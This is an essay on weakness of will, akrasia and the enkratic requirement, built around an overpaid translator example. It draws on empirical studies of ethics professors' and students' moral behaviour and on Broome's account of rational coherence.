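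In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman explains intentions by their role in planning. People make plans because they don't have time to deliberate afresh at every moment, and because they need to co-ordinate what they do today with what they and others will do later. An intention is typically part of such a plan. Suppose that on Monday the translator forms an intention to return the money on Friday. She now treats the matter as settled unless something relevant changes. She has to work out how to return the money, so she asks the client for his bank details. She also has to rule out incompatible options. If the £200 is all the money she has, she can want both to return it and to spend it in Lisbon, but she can't sensibly intend to do both.

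A person can judge that an act would be best without planning to do it. The woman who changes the subject when asked about the transfer may judge all week that sending the money back would be best and never look up the client's bank details. Because she never made a plan to send it, she hasn't abandoned one.

Some people make plans and then drop them. In 1999 Richard Holton argued that this, rather than akrasia (acting against one's better judgement), is what we ordinarily mean by weakness of will. He says the central cases are those in which people "fail to act on their intentions" (quoted in Dodd, 2007, *Weakness of will as intention-violation*).

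Abandoning an intention isn't always weakness of will. If you intend to run five miles tomorrow evening and break your leg in the morning, you aren't weak-willed when you stay at home. Holton focuses mainly on resolutions, which are intentions people form to resist inclinations they expect to have later. For example, you might resolve on Monday to run on Tuesday because you expect to feel lazy on Tuesday. If you then feel lazy and don't run, you have given in to the feeling the resolution was supposed to defeat. Holton thinks you are weak-willed if you give up a resolution when you shouldn't have. As Dodd points out, this makes weakness of will partly a normative matter. We can tell whether someone acted akratically just from what she did and what she judged best, but to tell whether she was weak-willed in Holton's sense, we also have to decide whether she should have kept to her resolution.

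The translator could keep the money in ways that separate the two failures:

| What happens | Akratic? | Weak-willed in Holton's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks all week that she should return the money but never resolves to. On Friday she spends it, still thinking that she shouldn't. | Yes | No |
| She resolves on Monday to return it. On Friday she spends it, still thinking that she shouldn't. | Yes | Yes |
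| She resolves on Monday to return it. On Friday, with the flight on her screen, she decides that a rich client won't miss it. | No | Yes |
| She resolves on Monday to return it. On Friday she learns that the client meant it as a bonus. | No | No |

Mele used surveys to test Holton's claim about what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will", and concluded that Holton's definition is too narrow. Mele thinks that ordinary people count it as weakness of will when someone acts against either her evaluative commitments (roughly, her judgements about what would be best) or her executive commitments (roughly, her resolutions).

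Holton and May (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, then ran their own experiments and concluded that neither Mele nor Holton had been quite right. They think the ordinary idea has no strict definition. Its central cases have several typical features, including acting against one's judgement and breaking a resolution. Neither of these two is enough by itself, and people become less willing to speak of weakness of will as the typical features disappear. The idea of a bird may work similarly, with robins as clearer examples than penguins. Whether the act is morally good or bad also affects what people say.

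Holton and May deserve credit for testing and rejecting a claim one of them had made earlier, but their surveys only show which people others call weak-willed. Two smokers could both know everything there is to know about smoking and still have different problems. One who thinks it best to give up but has never resolved to needs to make a decision, while one who resolved to give up on New Year's Day and bought a packet on the 3rd needs help keeping to a decision.

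### Preference reversal

Giving up a resolution often follows a pattern that psychologists and economists can describe with some precision. People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Suppose that someone values money according to this formula:

value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose someone has to choose between £50 on a certain day and £100 three days later, and she values each sum by dividing it by one plus the number of days until she gets it. Ten days before the £50 is due, she values it at 50/11, or about 4.5, and the £100 at 100/14, or about 7.1, so she resolves to wait for the £100. When the day comes, she values the £50 at 50 and the £100, which is still three days away, at 100/4, or 25, so she takes the £50.

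| Days until the £50 is available | Value of £50 | Value of £100 three days later | Which she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 | £100 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 | £100 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | Neither |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | £50 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | £50 |

Both rewards become more attractive as they approach, but the appeal of the £50 grows faster at the end. She has learned nothing new about the money, and the two sums are still three days apart.

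Whether her preference reverses depends on the formula. If she instead took 10% off the value of a reward for each day of delay, she would value the £100 at about £73 on the day she could have the £50, and she would wait. The £100 would also be worth about 1.46 times as much to her as the £50 at every earlier point, so her preference would not reverse. Under this formula, it could reverse only if she discounted the two rewards at different rates. In the Brains Blog discussion, Nora Heinzelmann notes that people may do this, for instance by discounting food more steeply than gold.

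Heinzelmann applies the idea to a woman who decides before dinner to skip dessert because she sleeps badly when she overeats. At the restaurant, with dessert minutes away and a good night's sleep still hours away, she orders dessert.

This kind of model doesn't explain every broken resolution. In a well-known experiment, children could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait and get two. Some waited for a while and then ate the one. According to the model, a child who at first preferred to wait for two should prefer this even more as the remaining wait gets shorter, because the value of the one marshmallow stays the same. Perhaps the children didn't know how long they would have to wait, and became less confident that the second marshmallow was coming. Researchers have proposed more complicated models that allow for this kind of uncertainty and for sudden impulses.

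### Akrasia and changes of mind

The woman who takes the £50 has reversed her preference, but she hasn't necessarily acted akratically. The formula gives each reward a single value at each moment, and she takes the one with the higher value when she chooses. Heinzelmann points out that the economic theory behind such models treats what a person chooses, prefers and values as the same by definition, so it can't describe someone who chooses the dessert while judging that she would do better to skip it.

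The numbers might measure how good the woman thinks each reward is. In that case she changes her mind roughly two days before the £50 is due, and she does what she then thinks best when she takes it. Or the numbers might measure only how strongly each reward attracts her. Then she may judge throughout that £100 is better, and take the £50 against her own judgement. Her choices are the same either way, so we can't tell from them which interpretation is correct.

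Socrates would prefer the first, since he thought people misjudge the size of a pleasure when it is near. This sometimes happens. Levy thinks many apparent cases of akrasia are really cases of "judgement shift", a term he takes from Holton. For example, someone sincerely judges in the afternoon that she ought not to drink. In the evening she sees a bottle and comes to think that tonight is an exception, because she has had a hard day or because it would be rude to refuse.

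Levy bases this on research on addiction. Dopamine cells in the midbrain respond strongly to unexpected signs that a reward is available, as if signalling that things are better than predicted. He suggests that the brain can remove the mismatch between prediction and signal by revising its model of the situation, so that the person comes to judge that she should have the reward. He calls it speculative to extend this idea to ordinary temptation. He also thinks that people are often wrong about their own best judgement. Someone who says that she ought to work tonight may be mistaking a judgement about what would be prudent or moral for her judgement about what would be best overall.

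Both are good reasons to doubt some confessions of weakness. But the second interpretation must sometimes be correct. A woman who takes £50 when she could have had £100 three days later hasn't made a mistake in arithmetic, and she may say as she takes it that she is being silly. Sam says much the same about his wine, and the art of measurement wouldn't help either of them.

Regret doesn't show whether someone acted against her own judgement at the time. The translator may feel ashamed in Lisbon because she knew all along that she was doing wrong, or because by Sunday she no longer believes the excuse that convinced her on Friday. Her thoughts as she paid for the flight would be better evidence, but she may not remember them accurately.

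The translator can protect herself without knowing which is more likely. The person in the table prefers the £100 until two days before the £50 is available, so they can choose the £100 before then and arrange not to be asked again. Levy thinks people often manage temptation this way, by avoiding what triggers it instead of relying on willpower. If the translator schedules the bank transfer on Monday, while she thinks it best and wants to do it, the money will be gone before she sees the flight.

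## How closely behaviour follows moral views

The translator's case shows several ways a person can hold a moral view and act against it, but not how common this is. To find out, researchers need to know both what people think is wrong and what they do. Professors of ethics are an obvious group to study because they think about moral questions for a living. If thinking about morality made people behave better, ethics professors should behave better than their colleagues.

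### Ethics professors

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. An earlier manuscript of theirs, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), describes the survey. They sent it to professors in five American states in early 2009, and 58% replied. The professors rated various acts on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then answered questions about their own behaviour.

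| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Rated giving 10% of one's income to charity as good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Typical share of income given in 2008, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
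| Rated not being a registered organ donor as bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Had a donor symbol on their driving licence | 68% | 65% | 69% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to call eating meat bad, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it the evening before, and that difference could be due to chance. More ethicists than other professors said they never ate meat, but people tend to understate how much meat they eat. Among professors who reported one meat meal a week, 21% had eaten meat at their last evening meal. Even if they ate it only in the evening, the figure should have been about 14%, or one evening in seven.

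These results don't show that ethicists are unusually hypocritical about meat. In the three groups together, 27% of those who called eating meat bad had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47% of everyone else, a difference of 20 percentage points. The share of ethicists who called it bad was 41 points higher than the share of professors outside philosophy. If the view makes the same difference to everybody, ethicists should have been about 8 points less likely than those professors to have eaten meat, and they were. The view makes strikingly little difference to anyone, given that more than a quarter of those who held it had just eaten meat.

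### Behaviour the researchers could check

Schwitzgebel and Rust checked some of the professors' answers against records. All three groups voted about 1.1 times a year, according to voting records from the five states. The membership list of the American Philosophical Association included 67% of the ethicists who answered the survey and 69% of the other philosophers. About four in ten of the philosophers who weren't on the list said they were members.

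Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students and asked about things like office hours. At least 83% of each group had said it was bad not to answer student emails consistently. Among professors who received all three emails, ethicists answered 1.9 on average, other philosophers 1.8 and other professors 1.9. Professors who thought it bad not to reply answered 63% of the emails, and the rest answered 61%. Of the 122 who claimed to answer every student email, only 31% answered all three. Some professors later explained that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised, which makes the claim to answer every email look less dishonest.

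To test generosity, Schwitzgebel and Rust promised half of the professors that they would donate $10 to a charity of the professor's choice if the professor completed the survey. Ethicists' response rate was 59% with or without this offer, while other philosophers' response rate rose from 59% to 67% with it.

Schwitzgebel and Rust gave each professor a point for each of seven kinds of good behaviour, such as voting at least once a year. Ethicists averaged 4.4 points, other philosophers 4.3 and other professors 4.5. Ethicists also didn't live up to their own standards more consistently. Across all the measures, the average correlation between how people rated an act and what they did was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors. A correlation of 0.20 means people's ratings account for about 4% of the variation in their behaviour.

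### Do ethicists know better without acting better?

Schwitzgebel and Rust considered the hypothesis that moral reflection leads people to discover moral truths that have no effect on what they do. If it is wrong to eat meat, the answers about meat fit this hypothesis quite well, because more ethicists knew the truth but they ate nearly as much meat as everyone else surveyed. But if the hypothesis is right, ethicists' behaviour should also match their views less closely than other people's does, because ethicists would see truths that others conveniently overlook. Schwitzgebel and Rust found this for charity and little else. The correlation between the share of income that people thought a typical professor should give and the share they said they had given was 0.33 for ethicists and 0.62 for professors outside philosophy.

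Ethicists who rated voting more highly voted more often, with a correlation of 0.36, while among professors outside philosophy the correlation was 0.01. Yet the ethicists didn't vote more than the others overall. Schwitzgebel and Rust point out that we would see this pattern if ethicists adjusted their views on voting to fit how often they already voted. People's moral views may therefore match their conduct closely because their conduct has shaped their views.

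*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) presents its results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over behaviour. The challenge depends on ethicists being otherwise like their colleagues. Perhaps people who find it hard to be good are drawn to ethics, and studying it brings them up to the average. No particular evidence supports this, but a survey taken at one time can't rule it out.

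The choice of acts matters too. Schwitzgebel and Rust mostly asked about acts that many decent people leave undone, such as giving blood. Nearly every professor said it was bad to steal $1,000 from a host, and presumably hardly any had done it, but Schwitzgebel and Rust didn't ask whether they had. Moral views may influence behaviour much more where everyone shares them and a breach would outrage other people. In those cases, though, it is difficult to tell how much of the behaviour is due to the moral view and how much to fear of outrage.

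### Germany and China

In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a version of the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Hou, Ding and Yu (2022) report in *The moral behavior of ethics professors* that the ethicists behaved no better on average than other academics, except that they condemned eating meat more strongly and said they ate less of it. The survey relied on self-reports, so the result on meat could partly reflect a greater wish among ethicists to seem consistent.

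Hou and colleagues repeated the survey in mainland China and also found few differences. Only five of their 368 respondents, including one ethicist, said that regularly eating meat was bad. Yet the ethicists reported fewer meals with meat in the past week than professors outside philosophy (5.2 against 6.6). A belief that eating meat is wrong probably doesn't explain this difference.

Hou and colleagues also say that ethicists were more consistent about paying dues to academic societies, because they valued it more than non-philosophers and did it more. But by their own figures, only 55% of ethicists thought it good to pay dues, compared with 71% of professors outside philosophy. Ethicists were more likely to pay (76% compared with 44%). The response rate was 8%, so it would be unwise to rely on any of these differences, but the Chinese results do not support the idea that ethicists are generally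 better behaved.

### A class on eating meat

Surveys of professors compare people who already differ, so a better test of whether a moral argument changes behaviour is to give it to some people and not to others. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, did this with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, expected the students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, after his work on professors, expected no detectable change.

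For one week, about half of the students studied the ethics of eating meat. They read an article in which James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They then discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could watch a short film with footage from factory farms. The other students studied the ethics of giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that it is unethical to eat the meat of factory-farmed animals, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

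Schwitzgebel and colleagues also obtained records of 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students made with their campus dining cards. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a cheeseburger, because cheaper ones were often drinks and snacks.

| Share of purchases containing meat | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| Studied meat, purchases of at least $4.99 | 51.6% | 45.3% |
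| Studied charity, purchases of at least $4.99 | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| Studied meat, all purchases | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| Studied charity, all purchases | 27.9% | 28.7% |

The students who had studied the ethics of eating meat bought less of it, so Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong. Many seem to have cut down slightly, but hardly any became vegetarians. He and his colleagues checked the receipts of students who bought little meat after the class and found only one who had clearly switched to vegetarian food. The researchers estimate that the effect lasted at least several weeks, and it showed no sign of fading in the period the records covered.

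A second test in the same study found no difference between the groups. Each student received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with several vegan dishes, and in both groups 10% of those who used it bought a meal without meat. Only a third of the students used the voucher, so this test could easily have missed a small effect. Students may also treat a free meal at a new restaurant differently from an ordinary lunch.

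### Did the students' moral views change what they bought?

Students who agreed more strongly that it is unethical to eat factory-farmed meat were only slightly less likely to buy meat after the class (correlation -0.13). Even for the statement "I plan to choose non-factory farmed or vegetarian foods when they are available", the correlation was only -0.22. So students may not have bought less meat because the argument convinced some of them that eating it is wrong.

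The true connection is probably somewhat closer than these figures suggest, because a student's opinion was a single answer on a seven-point scale and the researchers saw only the meals she bought with her card at certain restaurants. Still, Schwitzgebel and colleagues doubt that a change in moral belief explains the whole effect. A student who already thought that eating meat was wrong may have made a definite plan for the first time, such as ordering the vegetarian dish tomorrow. Another may have kept her opinions but found ham less appetising after seeing the film. All the teaching assistants for the sessions on meat were vegetarians, and some told their students so, which may have made vegetarianism seem more normal or easier to manage.

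The follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), dealt with some of these possibilities. This time 730 students read the same article and discussed it with teaching assistants, not all of whom were vegetarians. About half of the students also saw a film in class. The share who thought it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between students who saw the film and those who didn't. At the end of the session, 39% anonymously pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours.

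Dining-card records were available for 113 of these students. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of their purchases of at least $4.99, while the share stayed constant among 226 students who had not taken the courses. The fall may have been larger among students who saw the film, even though the film had no visible effect on their opinions, but 113 students are too few to be sure. The comparison group was also less similar to the course students than in the first study, because its members hadn't chosen a philosophy course.

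The pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and colleagues from following these purchases for a year or more. They describe another study by Andrew Jalil and colleagues that did cover a whole academic year. Economics students at Occidental College in Los Angeles heard a talk of about 55 minutes on how meat affects the climate and health. Meat meals fell from about 58% to 54% of their lunches and dinners, then slowly returned to roughly their old level by the end of the year. The talk mixed moral reasons with self-interested ones, so we can't tell which kind lost its effect.

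Philosophers have suggested two explanations for why a single class can change what students eat while years of studying ethics do so little to change how professors behave. Schwitzgebel has suggested that people mostly try to behave about as well as those around them. A class may change a student's impression of what other students do, whereas an ethicist already knows how her colleagues behave. Eddy Nahmias has suggested that professors, as students, already made whatever changes philosophy was going to produce in them. Under both explanations, a moral belief does little by itself to change behaviour.

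### Batson's coin

The professors and students could at least see what their views implied for their next meal. People can also avoid a conflict between a standard and their behaviour by applying the standard carelessly, as the psychologist Daniel Batson showed in simple experiments.

In 1997 Batson and his colleagues asked participants to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The stranger would think the tasks had been assigned by chance. Most participants took the better task, though hardly any said afterwards that this was the most moral thing to do. In a second experiment, Batson's team told 20 participants that most people consider it fair to toss a coin, and gave them one to use if they liked. Ten tossed it in private, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task.

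With a fair coin, nine or more of ten people would win the toss in only about one experiment in a hundred, so some of them must have cheated. A person who lost might have switched to best of three, or waited until the coin landed heads to decide that heads meant she won. Those who had tossed the coin also rated the way they chose as more moral than those who hadn't tossed it rated theirs. They evidently accepted that a toss was fair, even though some of them had not abided by the result.

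Batson's team later labelled the sides of the coin to show who would get which task, and most of those who tossed it still gave themselves the better one. But when participants sat in front of a mirror, those who tossed the coin divided the tasks about evenly. Batson took this as evidence that people often want to appear moral, even to themselves, while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. The groups were small, so the exact proportions are unreliable.

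The translator could treat the client's old underpayment in the same way. On Monday she thinks the £60 he still owes her has nothing to do with the £200. On Friday she decides it does, adds something for all the times he paid late, and concludes that she owes him nothing. If she has convinced herself, she isn't acting against her judgement by keeping the money. She would have been less likely to reach that judgement if the mistake had been in his favour.

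### From intention to action

Even someone who applies her standards honestly and decides to act on them may not do so. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in which researchers had changed what people intended to do. On average, a fairly large change in intention (0.66 standard deviations) produced a noticeable but smaller change in behaviour (0.36).

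Most of these experiments concerned health behaviour, such as exercise, not moral choices. A person who intends to repay a client may feel more obliged to follow through than a person who intends to jog, because failing to repay would disappoint someone else. But jogging is usually good for the jogger, while repaying the client leaves the translator £200 worse off.

Mundane techniques often help people carry out their intentions. One, studied by Peter Gollwitzer, is the if-then plan, in which a person decides in advance when and where she will act. Someone who intends to return money might plan, "If I have finished breakfast on Monday, I will open the bank's website and make the transfer." In 2006 Gollwitzer and Sheeran found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations in 94 tests of such plans. Their 2024 review with Olivia Listrom covers 642 tests and reports average effects between 0.27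 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The plans work better for people who are already strongly motivated. They add nothing to what a person knows about right and wrong, so their success suggests that some moral failures have little to do with moral knowledge.

Psychologists have also studied whether people behave better if they have a strong moral identity, meaning that being moral is important to their sense of who they are. Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer combined 111 studies in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. This is compatible with the externalist's claim that a moral judgement motivates people only when combined with a desire to be moral, but the correlation is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in behaviour. It also doesn't show that the desire came first, since someone who has volunteered for years may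 come to think of herself as a moral person as a result.

### What a mismatch can mean

A professor who rated eating meat as bad but had eaten beef the night before may not have meant her answer. Schwitzgebel and Rust looked for suspicious patterns, such as claiming to answer every email and then ignoring one of theirs. They found that 56% of the philosophers gave at least one suspicious answer, though many of these people had probably just misremembered. Oddly, philosophers who gave two or more suspicious answers condemned lying in surveys more strongly than the others did.

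Someone who says eating beef is wrong but orders it anyway may be sincere and only weakly motivated. Slight reluctance while ordering would be enough to satisfy judgement internalism, but a researcher who sees only the bill couldn't detect that reluctance. The small correlations between moral views and behaviour therefore do little to settle the dispute about amoralists, even though they can make amoralists seem common.

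She may also have been akratic, ordering the beef while still judging that she ought to order the lentils. None of these studies measured akrasia, because none recorded people's all-things-considered judgements at the moment of choice.

Someone who eats beef despite thinking it morally bad may still think it permissible, all things considered. Perhaps her host cooked it, or she is anaemic, or she doesn't think that avoiding a small moral wrong must always matter more than enjoying a good dinner. This possibility is especially hard to exclude with Schwitzgebel and Rust's scale, which they chose because it was simple and symmetrical. It ran from bad to good and didn't measure whether people thought an act was required or permitted. Someone can think it is good to give a tenth of her income to charity, give 3%, and have done everything she believes she ought to do. The question for the students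 was a little stricter, since it asked whether eating factory-farmed meat is "unethical", but a student could agree with that and still think that her tight budget justified buying chicken.

A researcher could tell some of these cases apart by asking people at the counter what they thought they ought to buy, all things considered, and then recording what they bought. But the question might lead some of them to order the lentils by reminding them of their principles or making them wonder who was watching, as Batson's mirror may have done.

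## What rationality requires of someone who believes an act is wrong

Suppose a diner believes that, all things considered, she ought to order the lentils, and then orders the beef. Many philosophers would call her irrational, but they disagree about what that means and whether her irrationality gives her any reason to change her order.

### Two senses of "rational"

Coherence rationality is consistency among a person's own attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip, 2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do it, but doesn't intend to get on her bike. We can tell that her attitudes are inconsistent without knowing whether she needs groceries.

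Reasons-responsive rationality means responding correctly to the reasons one has. A man who bets his life savings on a horse may have consistent attitudes, but he has strong reasons not to place the bet.

Suppose a translator is overpaid £200. She judges that she ought to return it, but changes the subject when asked when she will. She is incoherent whether or not people really ought to return overpayments. Another translator might keep the money because her horoscope promised her a windfall. She believes that she ought to keep it and intends to. Her attitudes are coherent, even though a horoscope is no reason to keep someone else's money.

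John Broome thinks rationality is just coherence, because how rational someone is depends only on what is in her mind. In one of his examples, Lois is about to eat fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois doesn't know about it, so she isn't irrational. Kiesewetter and Errol Lord reply that rationality concerns only the reasons a person's evidence makes available to her, and Lois has no evidence of salmonella.

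In *Reasons and rationality*, Broome gives another example, of a homeowner who has good reason to insure her house. She fills in the form and pays the premium, but hasn't read a clause that excludes houses with cedar shingle roofs, like hers. She has failed to do what her reasons require, but her mind may be exactly like that of someone who succeeded. Broome also points out that a person who does what moral reasons require, because they require it, shows that she is moral, not that she is rational.

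This is partly a dispute about what the word "rational" means. Whichever side is right about that, two different things can go wrong with the translator, and correcting one doesn't necessarily correct the other.

### Broome's enkratic requirement

The coherence requirement that matters most here is the enkratic requirement, named after the Greek for self-control. Put roughly, it requires people to intend to do what they believe they ought to do. Broome's full version, which Frápolli and Villanueva (2015) quote in *Enkrasia and de se Ascriptions*, has several conditions. Applied to the translator, it says that rationality requires the following of her. If, at a given moment,

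1. she believes that she herself ought to return the money,
2. she believes that if she intended at that moment to return it, she would return it because of that, and
3. she believes that if she didn't intend at that moment to return it, she wouldn't return it because of that,

then she intends at that moment to return it.

Broome explains the word "herself" with a story about a sailor who believes that the ship's mate ought to learn astral navigation. The old mate has just fallen overboard and the sailor has taken his place, but nobody has told the sailor yet. He isn't irrational if he doesn't intend to learn navigation, even though he believes that the mate ought to learn it and he is the mate.

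The second and third conditions limit the requirement to cases where she thinks her intention would make a difference. If she is sure the bank will reverse the payment overnight whatever she does, she needn't intend to return it. But the second condition seems to excuse some people too easily. A woman who has broken every resolution she ever made may expect to spend the money even if she resolves to return it. She then doesn't meet the condition, so she doesn't violate the requirement if she fails to form the intention. She may still have to intend something she thinks would work, such as asking her flatmate to make the transfer today, if she believes she ought to do that.

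The requirement applies to her intentions, whether or not she carries them out. If she tries to send the money but the bank's website is down, she has met the requirement. If she resolves on Monday to send the money but spends it on Friday, she met the requirement on Monday. She violates it on Friday if she still believes she ought to send the money but no longer intends to.

Read literally, the requirement is also violated by anyone who takes a few seconds to form an intention after reaching a judgement. Some philosophers want it to allow such delays, but it is hard to state a general rule for how long they may last. A woman who has been changing the subject all week has presumably had enough time to form an intention.

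A person can meet the requirement without deserving credit for it. *The Enkratic Requirement* (2013) describes a worker who doesn't intend to do something he believes he should. When his boss hints that he ought to try her new diet and exercise regimen, he takes it up because he is obsequious, a tendency he thinks he should resist. He now intends to do what he believes he should, but only by luck. The paper argues that rationality requires a person to base the belief and the intention on the same considerations. The translator wouldn't meet this stricter standard if she believed she ought to return the money because it belongs to the client, but intended to return it only because she feared his accountant.

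### Forming the intention or dropping the belief

The enkratic requirement has two readings, which differ in where the word "requires" comes:

- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires that, if she believes she ought to return the money, she intends to return it.
- **Narrow scope:** If she believes she ought to return the money, rationality requires that she intend to return it.

On the wide-scope reading, which Broome defends, rationality rules out only the combination of believing an act is wrong and not intending to refrain from it. Someone can avoid this combination either by forming the intention or by giving up the belief. On the narrow-scope reading, she must have the intention as long as she has the belief.

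Kiesewetter and Worsnip illustrate the difference with Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. According to the narrow-scope reading, rationality requires her to intend to do so. If people always have a reason to do what rationality requires, Ava has a reason to intend to kill everyone, just because she has formed a crazy belief. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and few of them can accept it. The wide-scope reading lets Ava become coherent by dropping the belief, which is obviously what she should do. (Whether coherence alone could show that her belief is mistaken is a further question.)

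Niko Kolodny and Mark Schroeder object that the wide-scope reading treats forming an intention to do what you believe you ought to do as no better than dropping the belief because you lack the intention. Way (2021) gives an example of the better response. You are running late, decide that a few more minutes won't matter much, conclude that you ought to stop at the deli, and so form the intention to stop there. The last step, at least, is good reasoning. Dropping the belief would mean thinking something like, "I don't intend to return the money, so it isn't true that I ought to," which is bad reasoning.

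Kolodny thinks that a requirement of rationality should guide people from one attitude to another, and that this one should lead from the belief that they ought to do something to the intention to do it. Kolodny (2007) argues that the contrast between wide and narrow scope matters mainly for requirements on such processes, and that some of these requirements are narrow. Broome and others reply that a separate rule forbids the bad reasoning, in which people drop a belief about what they ought to do merely because they lack the intention. The wide-scope requirement specifies only which combinations of attitudes are incoherent, and rules of this other kind determine how a person may resolve the incoherence.

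This reply seems to work, and the narrow-scope reading needs a rule like this too. If the translator resolves on Monday to return the money but decides on Friday that a rich client won't miss it, she then has neither the belief nor the intention. She therefore satisfies the wide-scope requirement, and the narrow-scope requirement no longer applies to her.

| The translator | Coherent on this point? | Responding to her reasons? |
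|---|---|---|
| She judges that she ought to return the money and doesn't intend to. | No | No |
| She stops believing that she ought to because a rich client won't miss it. | Yes | No |
| She stops believing that she ought to because she learns that it was a bonus. | Yes | Yes |
| She believes that she ought to keep it because of her horoscope, and intends to. | Yes | No |

Both readings give the same answers in the middle column. According to Fink in *The Property of Rationality*, Broome argues that the choice between them does not affect whether a person is fully rational. The choice does affect what an incoherent person has to do next. Neither reading identifies the fault of the woman with the rich client, which lies in how she gave up her belief, given that the client was just as rich on Monday.

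### From "wrong" to "ought"

So far the translator has believed that she *ought* to return the money. The woman who thinks that keeping it is wrong, but that her overdue rent matters more this month, believes only that she *morally* ought to return it.

Broome's enkratic requirement doesn't apply to someone who believes only that an act is morally wrong, because he intends his "ought" to be unqualified, not short for "morally ought" or "ought for the sake of one's own interests". Fritz, in *Akrasia and Epistemic Impurism*, similarly defines akrasia using the all-things-considered "ought", which he describes in Philippa Foot's words as "free floating and unsubscripted". Normative pluralists deny that there is such an "ought", and if they are right, the enkratic requirement has nothing to apply to.

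If there is one, the translator needs another premise to get from her moral belief to the belief that matters:

1. Keeping the money is wrong.
2. If an act is wrong, then, all things considered, one ought not to do it.
3. So, all things considered, I ought not to keep the money.

The enkratic requirement applies only if she believes that she ought, all things considered, to return the money. It concerns her own attitudes, so what matters is whether she believes that moral reasons always prevail over other reasons, not whether they do. If they do but she doesn't believe it, she can coherently keep the money. If they don't but she believes they do, and concludes that she ought to return the money, she is incoherent unless she intends to return it.

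### Do moral reasons always prevail?

One argument for the second line is that a moral verdict already reflects other considerations. It isn't wrong to break a lunch appointment to go to hospital. If the translator and her children were about to be evicted, perhaps it wouldn't be wrong for her to keep the £200 for a month. So when we conclude that keeping it *is* wrong, we have already considered her rent, and she can't appeal to it again.

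But morality may not give her interests the weight they have for her. An impartial morality counts her rent as one person's problem among many, but she may have a special reason to care about it because the flat is her home. If so, weighing everything together could support a different act from the one morality requires.

Stephen Darwall and Douglas Portmore have developed a stronger argument, which starts from blame. We blame people who knowingly do wrong without an excuse. But it seems unfair to blame someone for doing what she had most reason to do, because she can answer that she did what she ought to have done. If wrongdoing without an excuse always deserves blame, people must always have most reason to avoid it.

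An opponent can say that when we blame people, we hold them only to moral standards. A referee rightly penalises a defender for a deliberate foul, even if the foul saved the match and the defender had every reason to commit it. The comparison is imperfect because the defender can accept the penalty without feeling guilty, whereas when we blame someone, we seem to demand that she regret what she did. The argument from blame therefore has some force, but someone who rejects the second line is likely to reject the argument's view of blame too.

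Henry Sidgwick gave the best-known reason for doubt in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought it self-evident that a person should aim at the good of all, because from an impartial point of view nobody's good matters more than anyone else's. He also thought it reasonable for a person to aim above all at her own good, because the difference between her life and other people's lives is real and important to her. He could find no further principle to settle conflicts between the two, and he called this the dualism of practical reason. Duty and self-interest would always agree if God rewarded the virtuous, but Sidgwick didn't think philosophy could prove that God does. Without such a guarantee, he thought, reason would support incompatible acts whenever duty and self-interest conflicted, and non-rational impulses would determine what a person did.

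If Sidgwick is right, and keeping the money is better for the translator even after she allows for guilt and the risk of discovery, there may be no truth about what she ought to do, all things considered. Derek Parfit defended a milder view in *On What Matters* (2011), that people often have sufficient reason to do either what is best impartially or what is best for themselves. The translator could then have sufficient reason to keep the £200, although she would still be doing wrong.

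Foot compared morality to etiquette to argue against Kant, who distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell a person what to do if she wants something, from categorical ones, which bind her whatever she wants. Foot thought that moral requirements give reasons only to people who care about justice or the welfare of others, and that someone who cares about neither can ignore them without being irrational. She wrote that such a man can be "convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She later came to think that practical rationality includes acting justly.

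Her earlier view draws support from the idea that practical rationality consists entirely in taking suitable means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) points out that this idea seems to threaten morality's rational authority. But a realist has little reason to accept it. If truths about right and wrong can be independent of what the translator wants, truths about her reasons presumably can be too.

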